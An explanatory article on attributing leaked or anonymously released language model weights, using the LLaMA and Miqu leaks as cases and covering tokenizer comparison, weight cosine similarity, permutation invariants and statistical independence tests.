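# Attributing leaked or anonymously published model weights to their developer

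## Two leaks and the four questions they raise

Attributing model weights means identifying the AI model in a set of files, and the organization that trained it, when the files have no reliable label. The problem is recent. Before 2023, firms such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let the public use their newest language models only through websites and programming interfaces. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the leak of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model. Ten months later, an anonymous account uploaded a model called Miqu, and this time the public did not know which organization had trained it.

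### What a released model consists of

A large language model extends a given text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next and adding it. Nearly everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, the trained numbers that make it up. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it, with or without the developer's permission.

In practice a model is a folder of files. When LLaMA leaked, the independent researcher Shawn Presser (shawwn on GitHub) listed every file and its size in *llama-dl*. The files totalled about 235 gigabytes and held four models. The smallest had a single weight file of 13.5 gigabytes, and the largest had eight of 16.3 gigabytes each. At two bytes per weight, a common way of storing them, that works out at 6.7 billion weights for the smallest model and 65.3 billion for the largest, which fits the folder names "7B" and "65B". The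 folder named "30B" works out at 32.5 billion, which fits the 33 billion given in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. This arithmetic is a quick first check on a leak, though a file of random numbers of the right length would also pass.

The weights came with some much smaller files. Each model had a configuration file of about 100 bytes, which gives the software the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers. All four models shared a half-megabyte tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces (tokens) that a language model reads and writes. The smaller files also included lists of hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A downloader can use the list to check that a copy arrived intact, but a list distributed with the files doesn't prove their origin, because anyone who altered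 the weights could compute a new one.

Models built for conversation also need a chat template, the fixed layout and special tokens that mark who is speaking. The page for *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, a later offshoot of Miqu, gives the template that the French company Mistral uses: a marker that opens the text, a tag that opens the instruction, the user's words, and a closing tag. A model trained on one template tends to answer badly with another, so uploaders usually say which one to use.

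Presser's list for LLaMA has no chat template because LLaMA had not yet been fine-tuned for conversation. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. For the two largest LLaMA models, Vice reported, this came to 1.4 trillion tokens, from sources that included Wikipedia, books, academic papers and GitHub. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that comes afterwards and adapts the model to a particular use, such as answering questions politely. An organization can also skip the expensive first stage by starting from somebody else's model, which is then called the base model of the new one. Developers can save a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, at any point in training, so one company may hold many versions of what the public thinks of as one model.

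### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to applicants from academia, government, civil society and industry laboratories, whom it approved case by case. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent lets downloaders pass pieces of the files to one another, so there is no central server to switch off. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post a day earlier and gives the poster's handle as "llamanon". Somebody then suggested on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA that the company add the torrent link to save bandwidth. A second suggestion followed with a link to an alternate set of weights, so at least two sets of files were circulating under the same name.

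It was clear that Meta had trained LLaMA, but not whether the files on 4chan were a true copy or who had posted them. A Meta spokesperson did not deny the leak and acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, the company refused to answer questions about the files' authenticity and origin.

Outsiders settled the first point themselves, because approved researchers already had hundreds of gigabytes of the official weights. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked version with the official one and that they matched. Presser reached the same conclusion another way. A torrent link contains a hash that fixes the content of every piece, and a torrent program pointed at files already on disk will start sharing them only if they match it.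 Presser fetched the files with a download script and pointed the program at them, and it began sharing at once. If the script was downloading from Meta's server at the time, the check ties the torrent directly to Meta. His notes leave some doubt about this, since he soon switched the script to his own mirror.

The download script also contained a trace of the leaker. While the torrent was still downloading, Presser looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working link to Meta's server. In an interview transcript that he posted as shawwn, he said it was the personal link that Meta had sent the leaker, who had included it in the torrent by accident. Meta disabled the link within two hours of his announcing the find. Presser expected that Meta could identify the leaker by matching the link against those it had issued. He doubted that a Meta employee was responsible, since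 the company had been sending such links to outsiders.

He was guessing about Meta's records, and no press account from that month says Meta named anyone. Analytics India Magazine went further and claimed that Meta had put a code in the model itself to catch leakers. This may well be a garbled version of the link. Di Ferrante's result also counts against it, because if Meta had marked each recipient's weights differently, an official copy sent to someone else would not have matched exactly (The Verge does not say how exact his comparison was). A match between the link and Meta's list would have identified only the person Meta sent the link to. A colleague who borrowed the link, or an intruder on that person's computer, could have made the torrent.

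Meta meanwhile tried to have the copies removed. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, staff member osanseviero announced in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had requested the removal of one LLaMA page, and invited both sides to explain their positions publicly. On 20 March, a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub the *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which targeted Presser's repository. GitHub applied it to that repository and everything copied from it, 403 repositories in all.

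### Miqu, January 2024

On or about 28 January 2024, an account called Miqu Dev (miqudev) uploaded a model labelled "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. An early version of the repository, *miqu-1-70b*, contained two weight files and a 491-byte description, which said that the model used Mistral's prompt format.

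A third weight file followed, and miqudev's final list gives the three sizes as 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion weights would take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. These files were smaller because they were quantized, meaning that each weight was stored in fewer bits, between about three and five and a half on average. Quantizing also slightly alters the model. Other users soon converted the files back to the larger format, but this does not restore the lost precision.

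The model performed very well, coming close to GPT-4, then the leader, on the EQ-Bench benchmark, and people began to guess where it had come from. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized" but added that nobody knew for sure. In a thread on the model's page, another user took the name for a reference to Miku, the animated Japanese singer. Some suspected that Mistral had leaked the model on purpose, since the company was known for releasing models by torrent with no announcement. Others suspected an employee or a customer.

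The best public evidence came on 30 January from the X user Teortaxes, whose post appears in Dataconomy's *Mistral Medium leak reveals Miqu 70b* (2024). He had compared Miqu's answers with those of Mistral Medium, a model that Mistral had not released but that anyone could question through the website Perplexity Labs. He gave little weight to similar answers to well-known puzzles, because a prankster could have trained a model to give them. But the two models also phrased their answers identically in Russian, and he could not believe that a prankster would have gone to that trouble. This is a good argument against a prank, but a weaker one against the possibility that someone had trained a model on many of Mistral Medium's answers in several languages, from which it picked up the phrasing.

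Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, ended the guessing on 31 January with a post on X. He wrote that the leaker was "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The files held a quantized version of an old model, with a watermark, which is a mark planted in a model so that it can be recognized later. Mistral had wanted something to offer a few selected customers quickly, so it retrained this model from Llama 2 as soon as it could use its whole computing cluster. Llama 2 was the successor to LLaMA, and Meta had published it for others to build on. The pre-training finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B.

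Mensch did not say what the watermark was, or whether Mistral had used it to identify the customer. In the Hugging Face thread *Might consider attribution*, one user asked whether the leaker had evaded the watermark by quantizing the model. Another replied that Mistral itself had given partners a quantized version, and that the leaker might have made the smaller files by reducing that version further. Mensch's post, as VentureBeat quoted it, also did not mention Mistral Medium by name. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Miqu beat the strongest Mistral Medium in some tests, which would be odd if the two were the same checkpoint. Teortaxes identified the right company, but perhaps only a model closely related to the right one.

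Mistral did not ask for the files to be taken down. Mensch's account proposed an edit to Miqu's description, and the thread has the same title as that edit. miqudev's page shows the edit as accepted.

### Four separate questions

Mensch's short post answered four different questions at once, which makes them easy to confuse. The first is authenticity, or whether the files hold a trained model at all and whether it is the one they are said to hold. The second is lineage, or which earlier model, if any, the weights descend from. The third is developer attribution, or which organization trained the model. The fourth is the route of release, or how the files got from that organization to the public.

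| | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Open at first; settled by comparison with official copies | Plainly a working model; its match to a Mistral model rested on phrasing, then on Mensch's word |
| Lineage | None: Meta trained it from scratch | Meta's Llama 2 |
| Developer | Meta, known from the start | Mistral, suspected within days and then confirmed |
| Route of release | Apparently an approved recipient of the weights; no name made public | An employee of an early-access customer; no name made public |

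Even if Teortaxes had proved that Miqu was the model behind Mistral's service, he still would not have known whether Mistral had trained it from scratch or started from Llama 2's weights. Two copies of the same model would produce identical phrasing in either case.

Suppose an analyst had instead compared Miqu's weights with those of known models and correctly found that they descended from Llama 2. The analyst would still have been wrong to name Meta as the developer, since anyone could have started from Llama 2. Mensch's description also suggests that Mistral did far more than light fine-tuning, since he mentioned pre-training and an entire cluster. Lineage is the same whether the second organization works on the model for an afternoon or for several weeks, so it is a poor guide to who deserves credit or blame.

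In those few days, the plausible explanations included a deliberate release by Mistral and a leak by a disloyal employee or a careless customer. Mistral was the developer in all three cases, so identifying the developer did not show how the weights had become public.

One piece of evidence can bear on two of the questions. The link in the LLaMA torrent led to Meta's server, which helped to show that the files were genuine. It was also apparently personal to one recipient, which helped to show how the files had leaked. It was much weaker evidence of how they leaked than of their authenticity, because tracing the leak to that recipient meant assuming that nobody else had used the link.

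### Who needs the answers, and how sure they have to be

A developer can often act on a leak with very little evidence. Meta could close a download link that strangers were using without a theory of how the leak happened, and a mistake would only have meant that one researcher had to ask for a new link. A copyright takedown requires somewhat more. In the notice to GitHub, the sender states a "good faith belief" that the use is unauthorized and swears, under penalty of perjury, to having authority to act for the owner. The notice contains no hash or comparison of files, and the sender does not have to establish who leaked them. GitHub's *Guide to submitting a DMCA takedown notice* (the DMCA is the American copyright law behind the procedure) warns that anyone who knowingly misrepresents an infringement may have to pay damages, and it urges a thorough investigation before sending a notice.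 The law therefore lets a rights holder act quickly and relies on the threat of liability to deter false claims.

People who want to use a model are more concerned with its lineage. Under miqudev's upload, users asked whether Miqu was based on Llama and whether Llama's licence terms therefore applied. It made no difference to them which of the customer's employees had leaked it.

A court case against a leaker would depend on proving the route, which would require far better evidence. English and American courts generally require civil claims to be proved more likely than not, and criminal charges beyond reasonable doubt. Presser's method of matching a link against a list might be enough for a company to cut off an account. In a criminal trial, the defence would ask who else had access to the link, and the prosecution would want server logs, the defendant's computer and a careful record of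 how investigators had handled both.

After the LLaMA leak, legislators were concerned instead with whether Meta's release policy had made a leak likely. In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had used and what it had done since to track the model's spread. They did not ask who the leaker was, which matters less to that concern than how many people had a copy.

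The hardest case is one government checking whether another is keeping an agreement. Suppose two states have promised not to train certain models, or not to give them to third parties, and a forbidden model turns up on a seized machine. The accused state has every reason to deny responsibility, so an admission like Mensch's is unlikely, and a rival may have reason to plant the evidence. Other governments would also want to check the finding for themselves. Lineage alone would not be enough, since a state that published the base model may have had no part in its later development. Even a sound finding about the developer would not establish whether the state gave the weights away or had them stolen, which determines whether it broke a ban on transfers.

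## Tokenizers, vocabularies and chat templates as evidence

A tokenizer usually comes with the weights, and an analyst can compare it with published ones in seconds without running the model. A match is strong evidence that two models are connected, but often the only connection is that one developer reused another's tokenizer.

### How byte-pair encoding works

Nearly all modern language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression method from 1994 that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to splitting words. To train the tokenizer, the developer runs a program that splits a sample of text into words, and the words into single characters or bytes, which are the first tokens. The program counts how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs within the words and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats these two steps until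 the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. The merge list records the merges in order.

Suppose a tiny text contains "the" six times, "that" four times, "hen" twice and "at" once. The pair t+h occurs ten times and h+e eight times, so the program merges t and h first. The word "the" now consists of th and e, so h+e remains only in "hen" and its count drops from eight to two. The next merge is th+e.

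Now take a poultry manual with the same words, except that "hen" occurs seven times. Here h+e occurs thirteen times and comes first, which changes the later merges as well. The counts are in brackets:

| Merge | Plain text | Poultry manual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h (10) | h + e (13) |
| 2 | th + e (6) | he + n (7) |
| 3 | a + t (5) | t + he (6) |
| 4 | th + at (4) | a + t (5) |

Both tokenizers have tokens for "the" and "at", but they form "the" from different parts and share only the merge a+t. A merge list therefore contains strictly more information than the vocabulary alone, as *Train It and Forget It* (2025) points out.

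A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and two tokenizers match throughout only if the same pair is the most frequent at every step. Late in training the remaining pairs are rare and their counts are close together, so a single document can change which pair is merged next. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several tokens of StarCoder2, a programming model, to one file of solutions to a Wordle game. If two developers' texts had a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing at each merge, independently of the others, the chance of agreeing on all 30,000 would be 0.999^30,000, or about one in ten trillion. Merges aren't independent, so this is only an illustration.

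In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) trained tokenizers on random halves of a collection of 4,133 websites. The merge orders were much alike, but the vocabularies differed in enough rare tokens that the researchers could often work out whether a given website had been included. Similar text therefore produces similar tokenizers, but not identical ones. Two developers could still get identical tokenizers by training on exactly the same public dataset with the same settings, since the procedure involves no chance, but it would have been easier for one of them to download the other's file.

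### Comparing the files

An analyst should first compare the hash of the unattributed model's tokenizer file with the hashes of known models' tokenizer files. Matching hashes show that the files are identical. Saving the same tokenizer in another format changes the hash, so if the hashes differ, the analyst has to compare the tokens, their IDs and the merge rules.

If two tokenizers don't match exactly, the next thing to measure is how much their vocabularies overlap, though a high overlap doesn't by itself show that they came from the same developer. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) removed formatting differences and found that most tokenizer families shared a large part of their vocabularies, often over 60 per cent. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) counted how many of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens other models had. Mistral had 24,184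 and OpenAI's GPT-4o had 13,324, but Llama 3 had only 9,651, although Meta made both Llamas. Alibaba has also changed its tokenizer between versions. According to *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 share 131,612 tokens, about 49 per cent of their combined vocabulary.

Rare tokens should separate models better than common ones, but it is safer to compare the last merges than the last lines of the vocabulary file. *RAFP* (2025) compared the last 2,000 entries of three vocabularies and found that Llama 2 shared only 0.2 per cent of the combined entries with Llama 3, but 43 per cent with Mistral. The overlap with Mistral is probably high because tokenizers of the Llama 2 type list single characters after all the merges, and many developers need the same characters. A long identical run at the start of two merge lists is much better evidence than scattered overlap, because it means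 that one developer extended the other's list.

Developers add special tokens by hand to mark such things as the start of a text or a call to an outside tool. Unusual ones can be distinctive, though common ones prove little. When Land and Bartolo prompted Mistral's "large" model through its interface, it occasionally output a tool-call marker and a numbered control token. Both belong to the tokenizer that Mistral released with its 8x22B model.

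The chat template is evidence about a later stage of training, when someone fine-tuned the model for conversation. Miqu, for example, used Mistral's template although it descended from Llama 2. But any developer can fine-tune a model on any template, so a match supports a theory about who did the fine-tuning but isn't enough to establish it.

The last two checks, configuration keys and tensor names, are the weakest. The keys are the named settings in the configuration file, and they usually include the software class that loads the model. The weight files name each tensor, a block of weights with a particular job. Unusual names can suggest which developer's code produced the files, but developers share code freely, and anyone can rename a tensor without affecting how the model works.

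### Finding the tokenizer through an interface

Sometimes an analyst can query a model but doesn't have its files. Many services report how many tokens a prompt contained, because they charge by the token. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that these counts vary considerably with the tokenizer and the kind of text, so a series of counts can show which tokenizer a service uses. The counts also include any hidden instructions and the chat template, but these add a constant to each count if they stay the same between requests.

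Suppose a service uses one of the two toy tokenizers above. The analyst chooses four strings, splits them with both tokenizers at home, and sends them to the service:

| String | Plain tokenizer | Poultry tokenizer | Count from the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| that | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| then | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| hat | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| hen | 3 | 1 | 10 |

The service's counts are always 7 higher than the plain tokenizer's, but 5, 7, 7 and 9 higher than the poultry tokenizer's. The service therefore appears to use the plain tokenizer and add 7 hidden tokens. "Then" and "hat" did not help distinguish the tokenizers because both split them into the same number of tokens. With real tokenizers, an analyst can search offline for strings that give different token counts under each candidate.

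Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested this idea on pairs of commercial services. The score for a pair was the share of texts on which the two token counts differed by the most common amount. In the toy example, the score is 1 for the plain tokenizer and 0.5 for the poultry one. Chen used 30 texts, including Chinese, source code, emoji and long repetitions, and repeated each comparison three times. On the first 12 pairs, a threshold of 0.725 perfectly separated models of the same named family from models of different families.

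Chen then fixed the threshold and tested the method on 12 new pairs, where it did much worse. Six pairs dropped out because services limited or refused the requests or left out the token counts. Among the other six, the method correctly separated both pairs of unrelated models but recognized only two of the four related pairs. It missed a pair of Qwen3.8 models, which scored 0.54, and a pair of DeepSeek V4 models, which scored 0.43. The developer may have changed the tokenizer or the template, or the service may have counted tokens differently, but Chen could not determine which.

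A high score is therefore good evidence that two services split and wrap text in the same way, but a low score doesn't rule out a common origin. The result on unrelated models comes from only two pairs, too few to estimate how often the method would wrongly connect two models. An operator who wanted to hide a model could also report false counts.

### What a tokenizer shows without a match

Even an unfamiliar tokenizer contains information about the text it was trained on. The main work on this is from 2024. Developers have since replaced most of the models it covered, but its methods still apply.

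Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, inferred the mix of languages in a tokenizer's training data from the order of its merges. Suppose somebody trained a tokenizer on *a* copies of the plain text and *b* copies of the poultry manual, and its first merge was t+h. That pair occurs 10*a* + 10*b* times in the mix, and h+e occurs 8*a* + 13*b* times. Since t+h came first, 10*a* + 10*b* must be at least 8*a* + 13*b*, so 2*a* is at least 3*b*. This means the mix had at least three copies of the plain text for every two of the manual. Each later merge sets further limits. Hayase and colleagues gathered thousands of these limits, using sample text for each language, and computed the mix that came closest to satisfying them all.

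The method was tested on tokenizers trained for the purpose, 100 for each kind of mix. With five languages, the typical error works out at about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 for random guessing. The error was higher, about 1.3 points, when telling apart kinds of English, such as books and web pages. In a test with ten languages, using Wikipedia as sample text to stand in for general web text raised the error from about 0.015 points to 1.7.

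The method estimated that non-English text made up 39 per cent of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer, against 3 per cent for GPT-3.5's, and that computer code made up 58 per cent for an early Claude tokenizer. However, a tokenizer's training data may differ from the model's. For LLaMA, the method estimated 23 per cent books, while Meta had reported 4.5 per cent for the model's own training data, and Hayase and colleagues suspected that Meta had trained the tokenizer on a different mix. The language mix is also a poor guide to a developer's nationality, since companies train models for foreign customers. Land and Bartolo found tokens that seem to come from Chinese advertisements in the vocabulary of GPT-4o, which was developed by an American company, OpenAI.

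Land and Bartolo studied under-trained tokens, which are in the vocabulary but hardly ever occurred in training. Each token has a row of numbers in the weights, and if the token never occurs, its row tends to shrink towards zero or stay near its starting value. Land and Bartolo used such signs to pick the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens, then asked the model to repeat them. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1 per cent or more. Usually between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary met this criterion.

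Many under-trained tokens can suggest that a developer borrowed a tokenizer. OLMo uses essentially the GPT-NeoX tokenizer. Land and Bartolo tested 993 tokens in each model and confirmed 10 as under-trained in GPT-NeoX but 178 in OLMo, whose training data was less like the text used to build the tokenizer. A high count doesn't prove borrowing, however. Google's Gemma 2B had 3,161 under-trained tokens and Gemma 7B had 800, although they share a tokenizer from Google's own Gemini.

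An analyst can also test under-trained tokens through an interface. Land and Bartolo asked Mistral's "medium" model to repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, and it could not. This fits Mensch's account of Miqu, but Land and Bartolo already knew about the leak when they ran the test. A model trained from scratch with Llama 2's tokenizer might also fail on the same strings, so the result is better evidence about the tokenizer than about the weights.

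More recently, researchers have tried to determine whether a particular dataset was in the tokenizer's training text. Tong and colleagues found that rare tokens help with this but merge order does not. They measured the probability that an included dataset scores higher than an excluded one, so 0.5 is chance. Merge order scored 0.49, and rare tokens scored 0.69 to 0.77, depending on vocabulary size. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, gave more weight to the rarest tokens and reached 0.75 to 0.875. They reason that a common string becomes a token with or without any one dataset, while a rare string may need that dataset to be frequent enough.

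A company could in principle use this test to check a leaked model for data that only the company holds. A positive result would point to the company far more specifically than a language mix would. But at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, Jain and colleagues detected only 37 per cent of the datasets that were present, even with the largest vocabulary. The test also requires text similar to the rest of the training data, which an outsider may have to guess.

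### Borrowed tokenizers

A matching merge list does not prove who developed a model, because developers publish their tokenizers, often so that customers can estimate costs, and others freely reuse them. Llama 3's merge list begins with the 100,000 merges of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer, to which Meta added 27,744. Alibaba extended the same tokenizer for Qwen, and Stability AI modified it for StableLM2. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that the vocabularies of GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 form a cluster because of this reuse.

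A match means the two tokenizers weren't developed independently. It doesn't show whether the developer copied only the tokenizer or started from the other model's weights, because developers who start from existing weights usually keep the tokenizer. A match with a tokenizer that a company has never published would be much stronger evidence, since the developer would have needed access to the company's files or some way to reconstruct them. A company may still have trained a model whose tokenizer doesn't match its own, because Meta, Alibaba and Mistral have all changed tokenizers between models.

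Architecture is even easier to borrow, and in 2023 this caused a public dispute. The Chinese company 01.AI had released a model, Yi-34B, on Hugging Face. A user there, ehartford, pointed out that it used exactly the architecture of Meta's Llama, except that the tensors "input_layernorm" and "post_attention_layernorm" had become "ln1" and "ln2". He asked for the usual names so that existing software would work with Yi, but others in the thread suspected 01.AI of trying to get around Llama's licence. Richard Lin of 01.AI apologized and said the team had renamed parts of the code during experiments and forgotten to change them back.

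TechNode (2023) reported the finding in November, and in February 2024 the New York Times claimed that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology by training its system with new data. The research group EleutherAI replied that the newspaper had misread the thread. Meta had published Llama's architecture, and others had invented most of its distinctive parts. A Google researcher introduced one in 2020, and researchers at a Chinese company introduced another in 2021. A developer can build the same architecture, give it random initial weights and train it from scratch. Hartford himself similarly said in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model* that models with the same architecture may have completely different training data.

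EleutherAI was right that the tensor names did not support the newspaper's claim. Yi's tokenizer was also some evidence against it. As another user noted in the thread, the tokenizer was new and had a vocabulary twice the size of Llama's, whereas a developer retraining Llama 2 would normally have kept the old one. But 01.AI could have retrained Llama 2 with a new tokenizer, and neither the thread nor EleutherAI's reply included a comparison of the two models' weights, which would have tested the claim directly.

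### Replacing a tokenizer

The easiest way to disguise a tokenizer is to renumber its tokens and rearrange the matching rows of weights, which doesn't alter the model's answers. *Train It and Forget It* argues that a model doesn't need the merge list to split text, so a distributor could leave that out too. Neither change hides the strings in the vocabulary, which an analyst can sort and compare.

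Fully replacing the tokenizer is more expensive, because the new tokens need new rows of weights and the model needs further training to use them well. *TokAlign++* (2026) fitted tokenizers from other families to Pythia, a group of fairly small open models. The models kept 98.3 per cent of their performance with Gemma's tokenizer and 99.4 per cent with Llama 3's, but only 96.2 per cent with Llama 2's smaller one. A developer with a modest budget could probably accept such losses, so a different tokenizer is weak evidence that a model is independent.

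Partial changes to a tokenizer tend to leave traces. Rakuten 7B, a Japanese model derived from Mistral's, has extra tokens for Japanese, which formed a separate cluster when Land and Bartolo plotted their measurements. The model also still had trouble with "febbra", a leftover fragment that is under-trained in Mistral 7B too. For StableLM2, Stability AI changed the borrowed tokenizer to split numbers into single digits, but the old tokens for longer numbers stayed in the vocabulary, untrained.

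Deleting suspicious tokens doesn't always work either. When Jain and colleagues removed the tokens that most clearly pointed to particular datasets, the score on their usual test fell to 0.55, close to chance. But the tokenizer then split text from those datasets into unusual fragments, and a test designed to detect this scored 0.69. Replacing the whole tokenizer removes most of these traces, but the model's inner layers still come from the old weights, and an analyst who has the files can compare those directly.

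## Comparing the weights with those of known models

Comparing a model's weights with those of its possible ancestors gives the best evidence of lineage. A developer can copy a tokenizer or architecture and still train from scratch, but similar weights are very hard to get without starting from the same ones.

A model's weights start as random numbers, which pre-training changes in many small steps. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and usually takes far fewer steps, so the weights stay close to their pre-trained values. A developer who trains a model from scratch starts from new random numbers. Billions of weights can be set in a vast number of ways that work about equally well, and the random start largely determines which of these the training reaches. Two models trained from different random starts can therefore give similar answers and still have almost nothing in common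 when compared weight by weight.

### Cosine similarity and its baseline

The usual measure is cosine similarity. The analyst writes each model's weights as one long list, multiplies the corresponding entries, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and around 0 if they are unrelated.

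Suppose a toy network has one input, two hidden units (the intermediate values in a layer) and one output. The weights leading into the two units are 3 and −1, and those leading out are 2 and 5, so the list of weights is (3, −1, 2, 5). If light fine-tuning changes it to (3.1, −0.9, 2.1, 4.8), the cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.999.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, found the same pattern in real models. The weights of models fine-tuned from LLaMA 7B had a high cosine similarity to the original weights, while those of independently trained models had a similarity close to zero. They also fine-tuned LLaMA with a penalty for staying similar to the original weights, and its performance quickly deteriorated as the similarity fell. Someone who wants to disguise a model therefore can't simply train its weights away from the original without damaging its performance.

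Unrelated weights should have a cosine similarity very close to zero. Suppose two 4096 by 4096 matrices contain independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each matrix has n = 16,777,216 entries. The sum of the n products of corresponding entries has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √n, and the product of the two matrices' lengths is about n. The cosine similarity therefore has a standard deviation of about √n/n = 1/√n = 1/4096, or 0.00024. Even a similarity of 0.01 is 41 standard deviations from zero, so it would almost never occur by chance.

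However, real weights are not independent random numbers. If the entries of both matrices average a tenth of their standard deviation instead of zero, the expected similarity is about 0.01. Training can also give unrelated models similar patterns, for example by making the same few rows large. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.034 between models from different families. By the calculation above, that would be 139 standard deviations from zero for a single matrix, so the average unrelated pair would look clearly related. An analyst therefore has to measure the similarity of many pairs of models known to be unrelated, preferably of the same size and architecture, and compare any new result with those.

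### Rearranged weights

Anyone can also lower the cosine similarity without further training, by reordering a model's hidden units. Swapping the two hidden units in the toy network changes the list to (−1, 3, 5, 2), and its similarity with the original falls to 14/39, or 0.36. But the network still computes the same thing. If the units replace negative numbers with zero, an input of 1 gives an output of 3 × 2 = 6 in either order.

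The same holds for a layer of any size. Let X be the input, W₁ and W₂ the weights into and out of the hidden units, and σ the function that each unit applies. The output is σ(XW₁)W₂. A permutation matrix P reorders the units, and its transpose Pᵀ restores the order, so PPᵀ is the identity matrix. Replacing W₁ by W₁P and W₂ by PᵀW₂ gives

σ(XW₁P)PᵀW₂ = σ(XW₁)PPᵀW₂ = σ(XW₁)W₂

The first step works because σ acts on each unit separately. When Tang and colleagues reordered everything they could in Llama 3.1 8B, the reordered model's direct similarity to the original fell to 0.043, about the level of unrelated models.

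Attention layers allow a larger set of changes. In these layers, the model works out how much each token should draw on the others. If H holds the vectors that represent the tokens, the model multiplies it by a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, and the scores are HQ(HK)ᵀ = HQKᵀHᵀ. Now take any invertible matrix C, and replace Q by QC and K by K(C⁻¹)ᵀ. The new product is QCC⁻¹Kᵀ, which equals QKᵀ, so the scores don't change. The separate matrices can change completely, though. If Q is the 2 by 2 identity matrix and C is a quarter turn, the new query matrix has a cosine similarity of exactly zero with the old one. (Llama and many other models also rotate the queries and keys according to each token's position, which restricts C but still leaves some choices.)

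Zeng and colleagues therefore compared products such as QKᵀ. Reordering the entries of the token vectors throughout the model could still change these products, turning QKᵀ into PᵀQKᵀP. But it also turns the model's table of token vectors, E, into EP, so the permutations cancel in the longer product EQKᵀEᵀ. Zeng and colleagues constructed three such invariants from the attention layers and the feed-forward layers, which are like the toy network. When Tang and colleagues tried four kinds of reordering on two models, the similarity of the invariants stayed at 1.0000.

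The invariants are less reliable after long further training. Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 on about 500 billion more tokens, and Tang and colleagues measured a similarity of only 0.018 between the two models' invariants. In *ATTNDIFF*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) obtained 0.51 for the same pair with nominally the same method. The two groups must have implemented it differently, for example by choosing different tokens for E, so a published threshold is only useful to someone who runs exactly the same code.

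### Tests that give a p-value

Reordering can also provide a baseline. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate a p-value, the probability of finding at least the observed similarity if the two models had started from independent random weights.

To test whether two models are related, the analyst measures their similarity, then randomly reorders the hidden units of one of them 99 times and measures the similarity again each time. Random initialization and the usual training algorithms treat all hidden units alike. If the same random numbers had come up with the units in another order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order, so every reordering of a finished model was as likely as the model itself. If the models are unrelated, the original order therefore has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the highest similarity.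 If one model descends from the other, each unit still corresponds to the unit in the same position, so the original order should give the highest similarity, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.01.

Reaching a p-value of one in a million this way would take almost a million comparisons, so Zhu and colleagues also used a shortcut. A program pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is a random shuffle, which would put all five units in the right order once in 120 times, or all ten once in 3.6 million. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines the results from all the layers.

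Zhu and colleagues tried it on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. All 69 related pairs had p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that the software could represent. The related models included Llemma, a mathematical model that had received another 750 billion tokens of training after Llama 2. Comparing the models' next-token predictions worked much less well. By that measure, CodeLlama was further from Llama 2 than two models trained from scratch in other runs.

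To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two copies of an open model, OLMo, on the same data from different random starts. The p-values for their weights were between 0.64 and 0.82 at four points in training, so the shared data did not make the models look related. Those runs stopped at 18 billion tokens, a small fraction of a normal pre-training run, but the p-value doesn't depend on the amount of training as long as the test's assumptions hold for at least one of the two models. A company can therefore test a stranger's model against its own without trusting the stranger, though it has to allow for chance matches if it tests many models.

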